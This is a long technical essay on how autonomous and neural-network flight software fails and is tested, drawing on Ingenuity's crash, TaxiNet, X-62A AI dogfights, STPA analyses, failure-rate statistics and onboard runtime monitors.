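The Mars helicopter Ingenuity crashed on its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, because the ground below was so plain that images of it held too little information for the navigation software. Its sixth flight had gone wrong because the software received good images with the wrong timestamps.

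Ingenuity's software picked out small features on the ground, such as pebbles, and followed them from one image to the next. At a height of 12 metres, a pebble that drifts across the view at 5 degrees per second means that the helicopter is moving at about 1 metre per second, provided that it isn't also tilting. To follow a feature, software typically tries different shifts d and looks for the one with the smallest mismatch between the old image patch and the new one:

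mismatch(d) = Σ [new image(x + d) − old image(x)]²

Here x runs over the pixels in the patch. Around a pebble, one shift fits far better than the rest. On smooth sand, every pixel resembles its neighbours, so many shifts fit almost equally well and a little camera noise determines which fits best. A straight ridge of sand is little better, because the software can measure movement across the ridge but hardly any along it. A pair of cameras has the same problem with a cable.

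JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports the conclusions of investigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the manufacturer AeroVironment. Engineers had designed the navigation system for up to five flights over flat, pebbly ground. By flight 72, the helicopter had reached a region of steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. According to NASA, it had crossed its widest stretch of such terrain yet on flight 70, a month earlier.

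Ingenuity's flight 72 was meant to be a short vertical hop. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered, took pictures and began its descent 19 seconds after take-off. At around 20 seconds, its navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

Without usable features, the software has to calculate its speed from the inertial unit, and small errors add up. If the estimate of the helicopter's tilt were wrong by 2 degrees, the software would miscalculate the sideways effect of Mars's gravity, and its estimate of sideways acceleration would be off by about 0.13 metres per second squared. Over the remaining 12 seconds, that would grow into a speed error of about 1.6 metres per second. By then, the controller would be holding the estimated sideways speed at zero while the helicopter slid sideways at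 a fast walking pace.

The 2 degrees are an illustration, but photographs taken after the flight indicate that Ingenuity did touch down with high horizontal speed. In the most likely sequence, it hit the slope of a sand ripple hard, which made it pitch and roll. The sudden rotation overloaded the spinning blades, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then vibrated so badly that the rest of one blade tore off at the root. Power demand rose until communications failed.

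Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, said that several scenarios fit the available data and that the team considered this one the most likely. The investigators had no flight recorder or witnesses, and the decisive images arrived six days later. SpaceNews quotes Grip as naming visually bland terrain as the root cause, "possibly in combination with high local slopes". The loss of features is better supported than the slope's contribution because it appears directly in the flight data.

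Ingenuity had flown 67 more times than planned, so its loss doesn't reflect badly on the mission. But the limit on its navigation was a written design assumption about the ground, which the mission could compare with pictures of the terrain ahead. Although learned perception also has limits, nobody writes them down for operators to check in this way.

### TaxiNet: when the training images stop matching

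A neural network's errors can grow when the images it receives differ from those it was trained on, a problem known as distribution shift. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet is a well-studied example because its task is simple. The network uses pictures from a camera on the right wing of a taxiing aircraft to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the runway's centre line and the angle between its nose and that line. A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer.

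*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how a team at Berkeley tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line at all times. The team varied the starting conditions, including six cloud conditions from clear to stormy, and let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds each time. Boeing had not told the team which images it had used for training, so they had to find the network's limits through testing alone, as an airline or regulator might. They learned the training conditions only after drawing their first conclusions, and then trained their own version.

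Other researchers have tested the same network, or similar ones, with specific changes to the scene. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) used a TaxiNet trained only on images from 8 a.m. to noon. The researchers ran it between 5 p.m. and 10 p.m. and, in a separate test, misaligned the simulated camera. With the camera misaligned, the aircraft consistently failed at its task.

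The steering rule shows why a crooked camera is so damaging. One published version, in *SAVER* (2024), is:

steering angle = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the reported distance from the centre line in metres and θ is the reported heading error in degrees. When the aircraft settles into a straight line, its steering angle and true heading error are both zero. If the network reports p correctly but adds a constant error a to the heading, the rule gives a steering angle of zero only when 0.74p = −0.44a, which puts the aircraft about 0.6 metres off the centre line for each degree of error. If the camera is twisted by 3 degrees and the network reads the twist as a change of heading, the aircraft would stay 1.8 metres to one side. That breaks Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement, and the controller would not correct it because the commanded steering angle is already zero.

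*SAVER* also measured the effect of degraded images. The simulated aircraft, a Cessna 208B, started 5 metres from the centre line with its nose 10 degrees off and taxied for 100 metres at 5 metres per second. With exact values of p and θ, and 5 metres between the front and back wheels, the steering rule should bring the aircraft to within about 10 centimetres of the line by the end. When the researchers added random noise to every pixel, the aircraft finished within 1 metre of the line less than 90% of the time. The test needed 381 samples to estimate this probability to within ten percentage points with 99.9% confidence.

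These tests took place in a simulator, where researchers can identify the cause of a failure by changing the time of day or the camera angle and leaving everything else alone. But simulated tarmac has fewer stains, repairs and old markings than real tarmac. The error in metres may therefore be quite different on a real runway, and a network trained on simulated pictures would face a distribution shift the first time it taxied a real aircraft.

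### Confident and wrong

It would help if a network reported low confidence whenever conditions were unfamiliar. TaxiNet's two outputs include no confidence score, but a network that chooses among categories normally produces one. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) turns taxiing into a choice among categories by dividing the safe range of distances into five bands and the safe range of angles into three.

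To choose among bands, a network typically calculates a raw score z for each one and converts the scores into percentages:

confidence in band i = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(z) over all bands)

If the left, centre and right bands have raw scores of 2, 6 and 1, the formula gives "centre" a confidence of about 98%. The percentages must add up to 100%, and there is no band for an image that doesn't look like a familiar runway. If the evening sun casts a long shadow that resembles a centre line, the network still has to divide the 100% among the same three bands.

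The confidence score can even rise as the picture becomes stranger. An unusually strong pattern, such as a very sharp, dark shadow, can widen the gaps between the raw scores, which raises the confidence in the top answer. Doubling the raw scores to 4, 12 and 2 raises the confidence in "centre" to 99.96%, whether or not the aircraft is in the centre.

Training does little to prevent this. The usual method penalises a network for giving the correct answer a low score on the training images, which pushes those scores towards 100%. Images outside the training set do not affect the penalty, so training does not require the network to give them low scores.

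Engineers can check a confidence score against held-out images and adjust it until answers with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time. Conformal prediction, the technique in the 2025 paper's title, replaces the single answer with a set of answers large enough to include the true one at a chosen rate. Both methods rely on a sample of images, and the basic guarantee holds when later images come from the same source. An adjustment made with morning images may not hold at dusk. Separate detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to catch such cases.

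A high confidence score on a wrong reading does further harm if the navigation software uses the score to set R, the measurement noise covariance, in a Kalman filter. The software then assigns the reading a small R, and the reading moves the estimate almost as far as a correct one would.

### Images made to mislead

An attacker can deliberately look for such mistakes. Changing a few pixels in an image can be enough to cause one, but this usually requires access to the image data after the camera has captured it. Someone with that access to an aircraft's computer has simpler ways to crash the aircraft.

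A printed pattern or painted marking is a more realistic threat. Researchers have misled road-sign classifiers with stickers and object detectors with printed patches, mostly in laboratories, in car tests or on recorded images. To work against an aircraft, a pattern has to remain effective despite motion blur and changes in distance, angle and light. It also has to mislead the network in image after image, because software that combines many readings reduces the effect of a single error.

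Apparent size matters most. To the example camera used earlier, pointing straight down, a poster 1 metre wide is about 8 pixels across from 60 metres up, roughly the height at which the MK30s crossed Tolleson. From 4 metres, the height of a package drop, it is about 125 pixels across. Laboratory results at close range therefore apply better to a drone hovering over a garden than to one in cruise.

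*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) also simulates a taxiing Cessna, but its network may resist fine patterns better. The software cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose and shrank each picture to 8 by 16 pixels, which averages away small details. Another taxiing network, in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), takes 360-by-200-pixel pictures and has more than two million adjustable values, so a fine pattern has much more to act on.

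A second painted line would still be visible after the image is shrunk, and someone could paint it without knowing anything about the network. A system that steers only by its distance from a line will follow the wrong one, but checking the aircraft's satellite position against a stored map of the taxiway could reveal the error.

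## What flight tests can reveal and what they cannot prove

Flight tests work well for answering questions that someone has already thought to ask. For example, a team could paint a false line on a closed taxiway and find out in an afternoon whether a particular network follows it. Flight tests are weaker evidence about conditions that nobody thought to create, and about failures too rare to appear in a few dozen flights.

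### Predicting each result before flying it

Engineers test new flight software in stages so that cheap tests catch most of the faults. In a *software-in-the-loop* test, the code runs on an ordinary computer and flies a simulated aircraft. In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, it runs on the real flight computer while a simulator supplies the sensor readings, which can expose delays and overloaded processors. Neither stage can expose an error that the simulator shares. For example, if engineers gave the same wrong mass to the autopilot and the simulator, the simulated aircraft would fly normally.

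Flight replaces the modelled dynamics f̂ with the real dynamics f. Test teams divide a flight into *test points*, each a single manoeuvre under set conditions, such as a level turn at 250 knots and 15,000 feet. They write down the expected result beforehand and compare it with the recording afterwards. The comparison is more informative than noting that the aircraft survived, because many divergences cause a small discrepancy at an easy test point before they become dangerous at a hard one.

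In the earlier example of an aircraft whose centre of gravity is 10 centimetres too far back, the tail surface moves further from its predicted angle as the aircraft slows down. If the difference is half a degree at 300 knots, it grows like this:

| Speed | Difference between predicted and recorded tail angle |
|---|---|
| 300 knots | 0.5° |
| 200 knots | 1.1° |
| 150 knots | 2.0° |
| 100 knots | 4.5° |

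A half-degree difference is harmless, but instruments can measure it. A crew slowing down in steps would see the difference double by the time the aircraft reached 200 knots, and a safety pilot could take over long before the tail reached the limit of its travel.

This works only if the tests can begin in easy conditions. On a crewed test aircraft, a human can take off and switch on the experimental software at a safe height and speed. An uncrewed jet such as the YFQ-42A has to take off under its own software, so its tests begin with slow, difficult flight.

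### Learned software in a real fighter

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it to test *agents*, trained programs that choose their own manoeuvres, for close-range dogfights (*ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). In early December 2022, agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each flew the aircraft with a safety pilot on board. Trimble reports a total of 17 hours in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*, presumably of flying time, since DARPA mentions multiple flights over several days.

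The opponents and weapons existed only in software, so a bad manoeuvre could not cause a collision with the opponent. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results. DARPA's announcement does not describe them, so it is hard to judge how much the flights differed from the simulations.

The teams could respond to such differences quickly. *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* (2023), from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), reports 12 flights that month, shared between DARPA and an AFRL team testing its own agents for longer-range combat. AFRL says engineers could switch from one program to another in minutes. An official on the AFRL team told FlightGlobal that it had updated agents using flight data and flown them again hours later.

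DARPA had planned an intermediate phase with smaller aircraft but skipped it, saving a year or more. The decision was defensible because the X-62A carried a safety pilot and flew under what The Air Current called "tightly constrained" conditions. Skipping the phase would have been harder to justify if the X-62A had flown without a pilot aboard.

In 2023 the tests moved on to real opponents. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the X-62A fought crewed F-16s after a build-up from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

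During the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the agent. This is good evidence that they saw nothing they considered an emergency, in fights whose rules and starting positions they knew. It is weaker evidence of how often the software reached its limits, because the X-62A also has automatic safety trips that can disconnect an experimental controller without any action by the pilot.

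### An opponent that reports its own position

The agents did not have to find their opponents. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the adversary itself gave the agents the data they needed, in a description that may have had fewer than 100 values. A fighter's own sensors can produce megabits of data every second, and software has to work out which parts represent another aircraft.

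The dogfights were designed so that the agent's estimate of its opponent, ê, was close to the truth. They therefore tested whether an agent trained on f̂ could fly an aircraft governed by f and whether it chose good manoeuvres, but left perception largely untested.

Real sensors would have made the task harder. According to Search, an infrared camera can lose an aircraft that contrasts too little with the sky, radar can give ambiguous ranges and speeds, and warning receivers can report threats that do not exist. Delay would also introduce position errors. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, a position that is half a second old is off by 880 feet, almost half the distance at which the two jets passed.

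In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced another series of X-62A flights, called Have Remy, in which an agent had to evade missiles. Students at the Test Pilot School designed the scenario and flew more than 100 test points. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) says the agent had trained on billions of simulated missions. The students also tried out software that measured how closely the agent's behaviour in flight matched its behaviour in simulation, automating the comparison that test teams make at each test point. Engineers then adjusted the simulation to match the flights and could send updates to the aircraft within hours. The Aviationist notes that it is unclear whether the team went through this cycle once or many times.

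That April, a programme called HAVE HEAT added perception to the test. The X-62A carried an infrared sensor pod that tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to an agent, which steered towards the jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights and describes the work as a move away from simulated target data. The company does not give the size of the tracking errors or the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. The pod also did some of the perceiving for the agent by tracking the jet.

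Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, says that the X-62 will receive a PhantomStrike radar and more computing power. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) quotes a 2024 Air Force request for a radar that agents could control directly and that would supply raw data for machine learning to process. An agent that points its own radar can prolong its mistakes. If it is wrong about where an aircraft is, it may search the wrong part of the sky and never collect the reading that would correct the error. Recorded radar data cannot test for this, because the recording does not change when the agent points the radar somewhere else.

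### Looking for false beliefs before the flight

Test teams need a way to find the conditions worth testing. One is *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works. McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, go through its four steps:

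1. List the losses to prevent, such as an injury or a wrecked aircraft, and the hazards that could cause them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives.
3. For each command, work out when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why a controller might do that.

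Every controller in the diagram, human or machine, has a *process model*, which is its picture of whatever it controls. In the fourth step, the analyst asks what false picture would make the dangerous command look sensible, and what feedback could produce that picture.

McCafferty and Bumgardner's team applied the method to a remotely piloted scale model of an Airbus A320 and found 73 unsafe actions among 33 commands. One was raising the flaps at low speed, which the operator might do if the aircraft was flying more slowly than they realised. The cause could be an incorrect airspeed display, which a search for broken parts would find, or a speed indicator with no mark for the stalling speed, which it would miss.

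Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, give the example of an uncrewed aircraft approaching to land with little fuel. It has no measurement of the crosswind at the runway, so its software estimates the wind from how far the aircraft is slipping sideways at altitude. The aircraft measures this sideslip correctly, but the wind at altitude is strong, so the software abandons the landing. The operator has received an accurate report from the ground that the crosswind is acceptable and expects the aircraft to land, so does not order it down. If the operator simply requests another landing, the software will abandon that one too, with less fuel left.

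In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a hypothetical test, "Have Leash", to find a system's requirements before anyone built it. A neural network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. A separate safety filter would change any command that brought the two aircraft too close, and a safety pilot would ride in the wingman.

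One of the paths to an accident begins with a sensor error that makes the aircraft's state estimate wrong. The network and the filter both rely on that estimate. Suppose the minimum separation is 500 feet, and the estimate puts the leader 200 feet further away than it really is. At a true distance of 350 feet, both programs calculate 550. The network continues to close in, and the filter allows it. (The distances are illustrative.)

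To deal with a faulty sensor, Hobbs and colleagues would have the safety pilot compare the instruments with the view outside. This works because the pilot's eyes do not depend on the sensor. The pilot needs to see outside, so the planned test would take place only in daylight and clear weather. An uncrewed wingman would not have this check, so a successful test with a pilot aboard would not show that the aircraft was safe without one.

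STPA has also revealed problems in a real test programme. Bowers's squadron used it before July 2023, when learned agents flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet. The aircraft was supposed to disconnect the agent if it broke limits on speed or altitude. The analysts found that those limits were hard to change, so the team could not test the mechanism without flying the aircraft to its real limits. They also found that "autonomy mode" on the remote pilot's display did not always mean the agent was in control.

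The method produces a list of dangers without probabilities, and the list depends on who takes part. McCafferty and Bumgardner found it weak at identifying specific hardware and software faults. But drawing the diagram showed that many of the team's assumptions about how the aircraft worked were wrong.

### A helicopter that mistook sandbags for obstacles

The autonomous UH-1 helicopter described earlier shows how much the choice of conditions matters. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) analysed 21 of its flights from December 2017 to May 2018. The helicopter's developer, Aurora Flight Sciences, had not planned the flights as a certification exercise, so Costello divided them afterwards into two groups resembling the stages of a US Navy test programme.

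The first six flights took place over prepared sites in Virginia. The helicopter had to find a level space with a radius of 10 metres, at least 10 metres further from any obstacle. The test team put out plastic equipment cases as obstacles. When they drove a golf cart into the landing area during an approach, the helicopter broke off and flew away as it should. It made 33 landings by itself, and the safety pilot never had to abort one for failing to meet the requirements.

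These flights still revealed divergences. On one, the helicopter strayed outside its planned escape route because the software had planned a path that did not match how the helicopter could manoeuvre. The deviation was safe, and engineers could use it to correct f̂. On another, the changing weight of the cargo seemed to make the landing skids touch down unevenly, and Costello recommended software that could sense the centre of gravity.

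The other 15 flights supported a Marine Corps exercise in the Californian desert, where the Marines chose the landing sites. The helicopter landed itself 46 times, once in dust so thick that the safety pilot considered it a full "brownout". The developers had feared that the lidar would mistake dust for an obstacle, but dust caused no trouble, while ordinary objects did. On one flight, the Marines had laid out sandbags to mark where the helicopter should land. The software classified the sandbags as an obstruction and chose another spot, so the safety pilot took over. On another flight, Marines needed water at a site with scattered bushes, and the pilot again had to land because the software could not find a space that met its rules.

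The lidar had detected real objects, but the software treated anything at least 11 inches high as a large obstacle, including tumbleweed that the rotor would have blown away. In Endsley's terms, this was a failure of comprehension rather than perception. Testing with equipment cases would not have revealed it, because a case is a real obstacle.

Costello concluded that the system was neither effective nor suitable for the mission, and senior naval officers who qualify helicopter pilots agreed unanimously. That verdict is fair about the system's usefulness but harsh about its safety, because nearly all the landing errors were on the cautious side and a demonstration aircraft has good reason to keep large margins. The near misses with trees mentioned earlier are more worrying, and they fell outside the landing task that Costello scored.

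### Virtual buildings over a real field

NASA's Langley Research Center took a more gradual approach with a drone that monitored hazards during flight. Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe the drone in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. It had eight propellers and a research computer separate from its autopilot. The computer could command the autopilot to hover if an obstacle was within 50 feet, to fly to a chosen landing place if the pilot's radio link failed, or to land immediately if the battery had less than 200 seconds left.

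For the first 61 flights, the computer was not connected to the autopilot, so its mistakes could not affect the flight. It recorded what it would have done, and the researchers checked afterwards whether each decision was right. They then connected it for another 54 flights and gave the pilot a switch to disconnect it.

The test range had no buildings or crowds, so the researchers added virtual ones to the computer's data. On one flight, the drone approached a virtual building and a dense virtual crowd at the same time. The building required a hover, but the computer prioritized the risk of falling on people and sent the drone towards a landing place. On another flight, two unplanned events occurred in addition to the virtual ones. A weak telemetry signal triggered the autopilot's own return procedure, and the battery ran low.

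Ancel and colleagues say that the virtual hazards gave good verification but "did not achieve full validation". *Verification* checks whether software follows its specification, and *validation* checks whether the specified behaviour works in the real world. The buildings existed only in the computer's database, so its data about them could not be wrong. The tests could not include a crane missing from the database, like the one the MK30s hit in Arizona. The risk calculation also used a fixed wind speed of 8 metres per second.

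### How much a clean record proves

All of these programmes were short. To see what a short record can prove, suppose that software fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour, and that each failure is independent of the others. The chance of no failures in n hours is then:

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

A low rate makes a clean record likely, but so does a short test. The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

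e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Any higher rate would make the clean record even less likely. Engineers call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

If "no major issues" means no failures, the bound for the 17 hours flown in December 2022 is 3/17, or about 0.18 failures per hour. At this level of confidence, those flights rule out software that fails more often than about once every five and a half hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the flights alone cannot show it. If the four teams shared the time equally, each program flew for about four and a quarter hours, and the bound for each is about 0.7 failures per hour.

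By the same formula, Costello's 33 scripted landings without a safety abort put the failure rate below about 9% per landing. The YFQ-42A's new autopilot had made about 43 flights. Even if none had failed, that would only have put the failure rate below about 7% per flight.

Regulators commonly ask that catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems occur less than once per billion flight hours. The table shows how long ten aircraft would have to fly around the clock without a failure to demonstrate different failure rates.

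| Failure rate to demonstrate | Hours without a failure | Time for ten aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | About 12 days |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | About 34 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | About 34,000 years |

Three billion hours of testing is already out of reach, and a single failure during the test would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n and lengthen the test by more than half. Hobbs and colleagues say that testing may need hundreds of billions of hours, but they cite a study of how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive, so their figure does not transfer directly to aircraft.

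Aviation usually works around this by combining evidence. If two independent channels each flew 100,000 hours without failing, each would have a failure rate bound of 3 in 100,000 per hour. The chance of both failing in the same hour would then be about 9 in 10 billion, just under one in a billion. This works for parts that wear out separately, but not for parts that can share a common-mode failure, such as two computers running the same software.

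Lockheed Martin's billions of simulated missions are excellent evidence about how an agent behaves in the simulator, but they are not independent trials because they all share the simulator's errors.

The 3/n bound also depends on the tests resembling real use. Even many hours in clear desert air provide little evidence about flight in icing cloud. Test crews sometimes fly harder manoeuvres than an ordinary mission would need, which makes a clean record more impressive, but they also avoid bad weather and cancel flights when something looks wrong. The bound also depends on the team noticing failures, because a wrong state estimate that does no harm will count as a success unless they compare it with an independent measurement.

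Finally, n counts hours on one version of the software. Suppose a drone has flown 1,000 hours without a failure, which gives a bound of 0.003 per hour, and then receives an update. Taken alone, the first 10 failure-free hours on the new version give a bound of 0.3 per hour. The earlier flights still count as evidence for any parts that the engineers can show the update did not affect. The update behind the MK30 test crashes altered the readings that the landing logic relied on. More than 100,000 lines of the X-62A's software changed over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so most of its flight record came from earlier versions than the one that flew the last dogfight.

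Engineers can recover some of the lost evidence by feeding recordings from old flights to the new version of the software and checking its commands. But each recording contains what the sensors measured while the old version was flying. Once the new version commands a left turn where the old one turned right, the rest of the recording describes a flight that the new version would not have made.

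## Detecting a wrong model during flight

Test teams compare predictions with recordings after the aircraft lands. Onboard software can make similar comparisons while there is still time to act. It can check for disagreement between a sensor reading and the prediction, between two sensors, or between the flight data and a rule engineers wrote beforehand.

### A sudden error of 60 metres

The Kalman update already produces the number that the simplest check needs, the residual:

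r = z − ẑ

Here z is the sensor's reading and ẑ is the reading that the model predicted. A residual of 5 metres is normal for a sensor accurate to 10 metres and alarming for one accurate to 10 centimetres, so the software scales it by its expected spread:

score = r²/S, where S = P + R

S is the variance the residual should have if the prediction and the sensor are both working normally. A score of 9 means the residual is three standard deviations from zero, and a score of 25 means five. If the errors follow a bell curve, chance alone produces a score above 9 about once in 370 readings and one above 25 about once in 1.7 million.

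The drone from the earlier example is hovering at 100 metres with P = 4 and R = 1, so S = 5. Its altimeter then reads 160 metres. The residual is 60 and the score is 3,600/5 = 720. This exceeds the threshold of 25, so the software rejects the first false reading and the estimate stays at 100 metres.

Rejecting bad readings helps only for a while if the drone has no other source of height. While the software rejects readings, P keeps growing, and so does S. In this example P rises by 3.2 between readings. After 44 rejections, S has passed 144 and the score of the same 60-metre error has dropped below 25, so the software accepts the reading. By then the gain K is about 0.99, so the estimate jumps almost the full 60 metres at once.

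Designers therefore need to treat a long run of rejected readings as a fault. According to *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025), the widely used PX4 autopilot ignores a reading whose test ratio exceeds 1, and prolonged rejection is a sign of spoofing or a bad sensor.

### The same error, arriving slowly

Now suppose that the altimeter's error grows by 20 centimetres with each reading. Every update pulls the estimate towards the false reading, so the residual has no chance to build up. It settles at the size where each correction matches the drift d:

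K × r = d, so r = d/K = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 metres

That gives a score of 0.0125, compared with an average of 1 for ordinary noise. After 300 readings, the altimeter is off by 60 metres and the estimate is off by almost exactly as much, but the drift has never brought the score near the threshold.

Averaging many residuals makes a steady drift easier to detect, because the random noise tends to cancel out. The standard deviation of an average of n residuals is √(S/n), where S is the variance of a single residual. An average residual of 0.25 metres is five standard deviations from zero only after 2,000 readings, and by then the height estimate is wrong by 400 metres. A drift five times faster reaches the same threshold after 80 readings, when the error is 80 metres.

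*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) reports a test of a monitor that smooths residuals in this way. Its threshold allowed false alarms in 5% of runs without an attack. The monitor detected all ten attacks that shifted the satellite-derived position at 1 centimetre per second, but only one in ten at half that speed, which is hardly better than its false-alarm rate. A check against an independent position source detected every attack.

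An attacker who shifts an aircraft's estimated position by half a centimetre per second needs more than three hours to move it 60 metres. A delivery drone would have landed long before then. The weakness matters more for surveillance aircraft that stay up all day. On a real aircraft, gusts and vibration would probably allow faster drifts to go undetected.

### Using spare measurements

A satellite receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and the time. With more than four, it can check whether all the signals fit a single position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz et al., 2025) applies the same idea to a camera. A neural network marks the four corners of a runway in an image and gives an expected error for each. The software knows the runway's real shape, so it finds the aircraft position and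 orientation that best explain the corners, then calculates where each corner should have appeared.

Four corners supply eight coordinates, and position and orientation use up six. The remaining two allow a check. If the errors are random and the expected sizes are right, the sum of the scaled, squared residuals exceeds a threshold T with probability:

P(score > T) = e^(−T/2)

For one false alarm in 1,000 images, T is 13.8.

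In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could produce that view, so the residuals were large. The researchers then added the same error to the predictions for all their validation images, and the resulting scores were clearly separate from the normal ones.

That mistake was easier to detect because it distorted the runway's shape. If a twisted camera shifts all four corners together, they still look like a plausible runway, but seen from the wrong place. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their check cannot detect a fault when the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated.

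The check also depends on accurate error estimates. The network slightly underestimated its errors, and the researchers suggest widening its expected errors by about 20% for safety-critical use. Without that correction, the scores would be 1.44 times too high, and the false-alarm rate would rise from one in 1,000 to about eight in 1,000.

### Rules for streams of flight data

Residuals suit continuous quantities such as height and position, but engineers also want to check events, such as whether the aircraft has crossed a boundary or switched modes when it should. A *stream monitor* reads flight data as it arrives, computes further values from it, and raises an alarm when a specified condition becomes true. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) names two major trials of stream monitors on aircraft, one at the German Aerospace Center and one at the manufacturer Volocopter.

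The German Aerospace Center flies a family of uncrewed research aircraft called ARTIS. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, give this introductory rule:

1. Take each height reading as input.
2. Once a second, compute the average height over the last two minutes.
3. Find the difference between the current height and that average.
4. Issue a warning if the difference exceeds 50.

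If the unit is metres, the rule catches a sudden 60-metre jump but misses any drift slower than about 0.8 metres per second. It also depends on assumptions about how the aircraft will fly, because an ordinary climb at 1 metre per second leaves the two-minute average 60 metres behind and triggers a warning.

A tool turns the rules into a working monitor. It checks them for inconsistencies, calculates how much memory they need, and then translates them into a circuit design for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure. The monitor runs on its own chip, so it cannot take processor time from the flight computer. Each of the three ARTIS rule sets needed less than 600 bytes of memory and at most about 2 watts.

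The team replayed recordings from earlier missions through the monitor, which detected all 12 crossings of a *geofence*, the virtual boundary of the permitted area. For another recording, people had pushed an aircraft by hand around an enclosed yard whose walls reflected satellite signals. Replaying it produced 113 alarms about the satellite receiver alone and 36 about disagreement between the receiver and the inertial unit. Many of the 113 had the same cause, such as too few satellites, so the number of alarms is a poor measure of the number of faults. The team had not yet done the flight test.

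The disagreement rule shows how hard thresholds are to choose. A short version in the paper adds up accelerations to get a position, and raises an alarm if this differs from the satellite position by more than half a metre. Even when the satellite receiver is working correctly, an acceleration error of only 0.01 metres per second squared produces that difference in ten seconds. The full version compares ten-second averages instead, so old errors stop affecting the result.

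### From an English sentence to running code

NASA's ICAROUS software helps drones avoid obstacles and other aircraft without constant human supervision. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) traces one of the software's safety rules from requirement to code. The rule is that a drone in flight must stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from any intruder.

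An engineer enters the rule in a restricted form of English, with separate fields for when it applies, what it applies to and what must be true. A tool called FRET translates the entry into temporal logic, a mathematical notation for statements about time. Here the statement is that one of the two distances exceeds its limit at every moment of the flight. A second tool, Copilot, generates a C program that evaluates the statement at each step using a fixed amount of memory. A third tool connects the program to the data inside ICAROUS.

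The restricted English is meant to remove ambiguity like that in the paper's own description, elsewhere, of the same setting as 250 feet horizontally "and" 50 feet vertically. Taken literally, that would make an aircraft 1,000 feet directly overhead a violation.

Integrating monitors into ICAROUS raised practical problems. FRET lets engineers invent names for the quantities in a rule, but a monitor works only if each name matches a signal that ICAROUS has. Operators also usually install ICAROUS once and change only its settings between flights, whereas adding a rule means installing new code before take-off. Dutle and colleagues, whose project was still in progress, suggest installing common rules in advance and leaving only their numbers adjustable.

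*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors for Volocopter's cargo drone. One rule requires any computer that receives remote-control commands to switch to its secondary controller within 200 milliseconds of losing its main one. The monitor starts a timer when the connection is lost and reports a violation if the timer runs out before the switch.

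The engineers tested their rules on log files, in simulation and on flight hardware, and tested some of them in the air. The data formats changed between stages, so the team built a separate layer to translate the data, which let them keep the tested rules unchanged. In a test flight, the monitor sent its results to the remote pilot's ground station. Baumeister and colleagues do not describe any fault that it caught in flight, so the trial is better evidence that such a monitor can fit into aircraft development than that it prevents accidents.

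### Proving that the monitor's code is right

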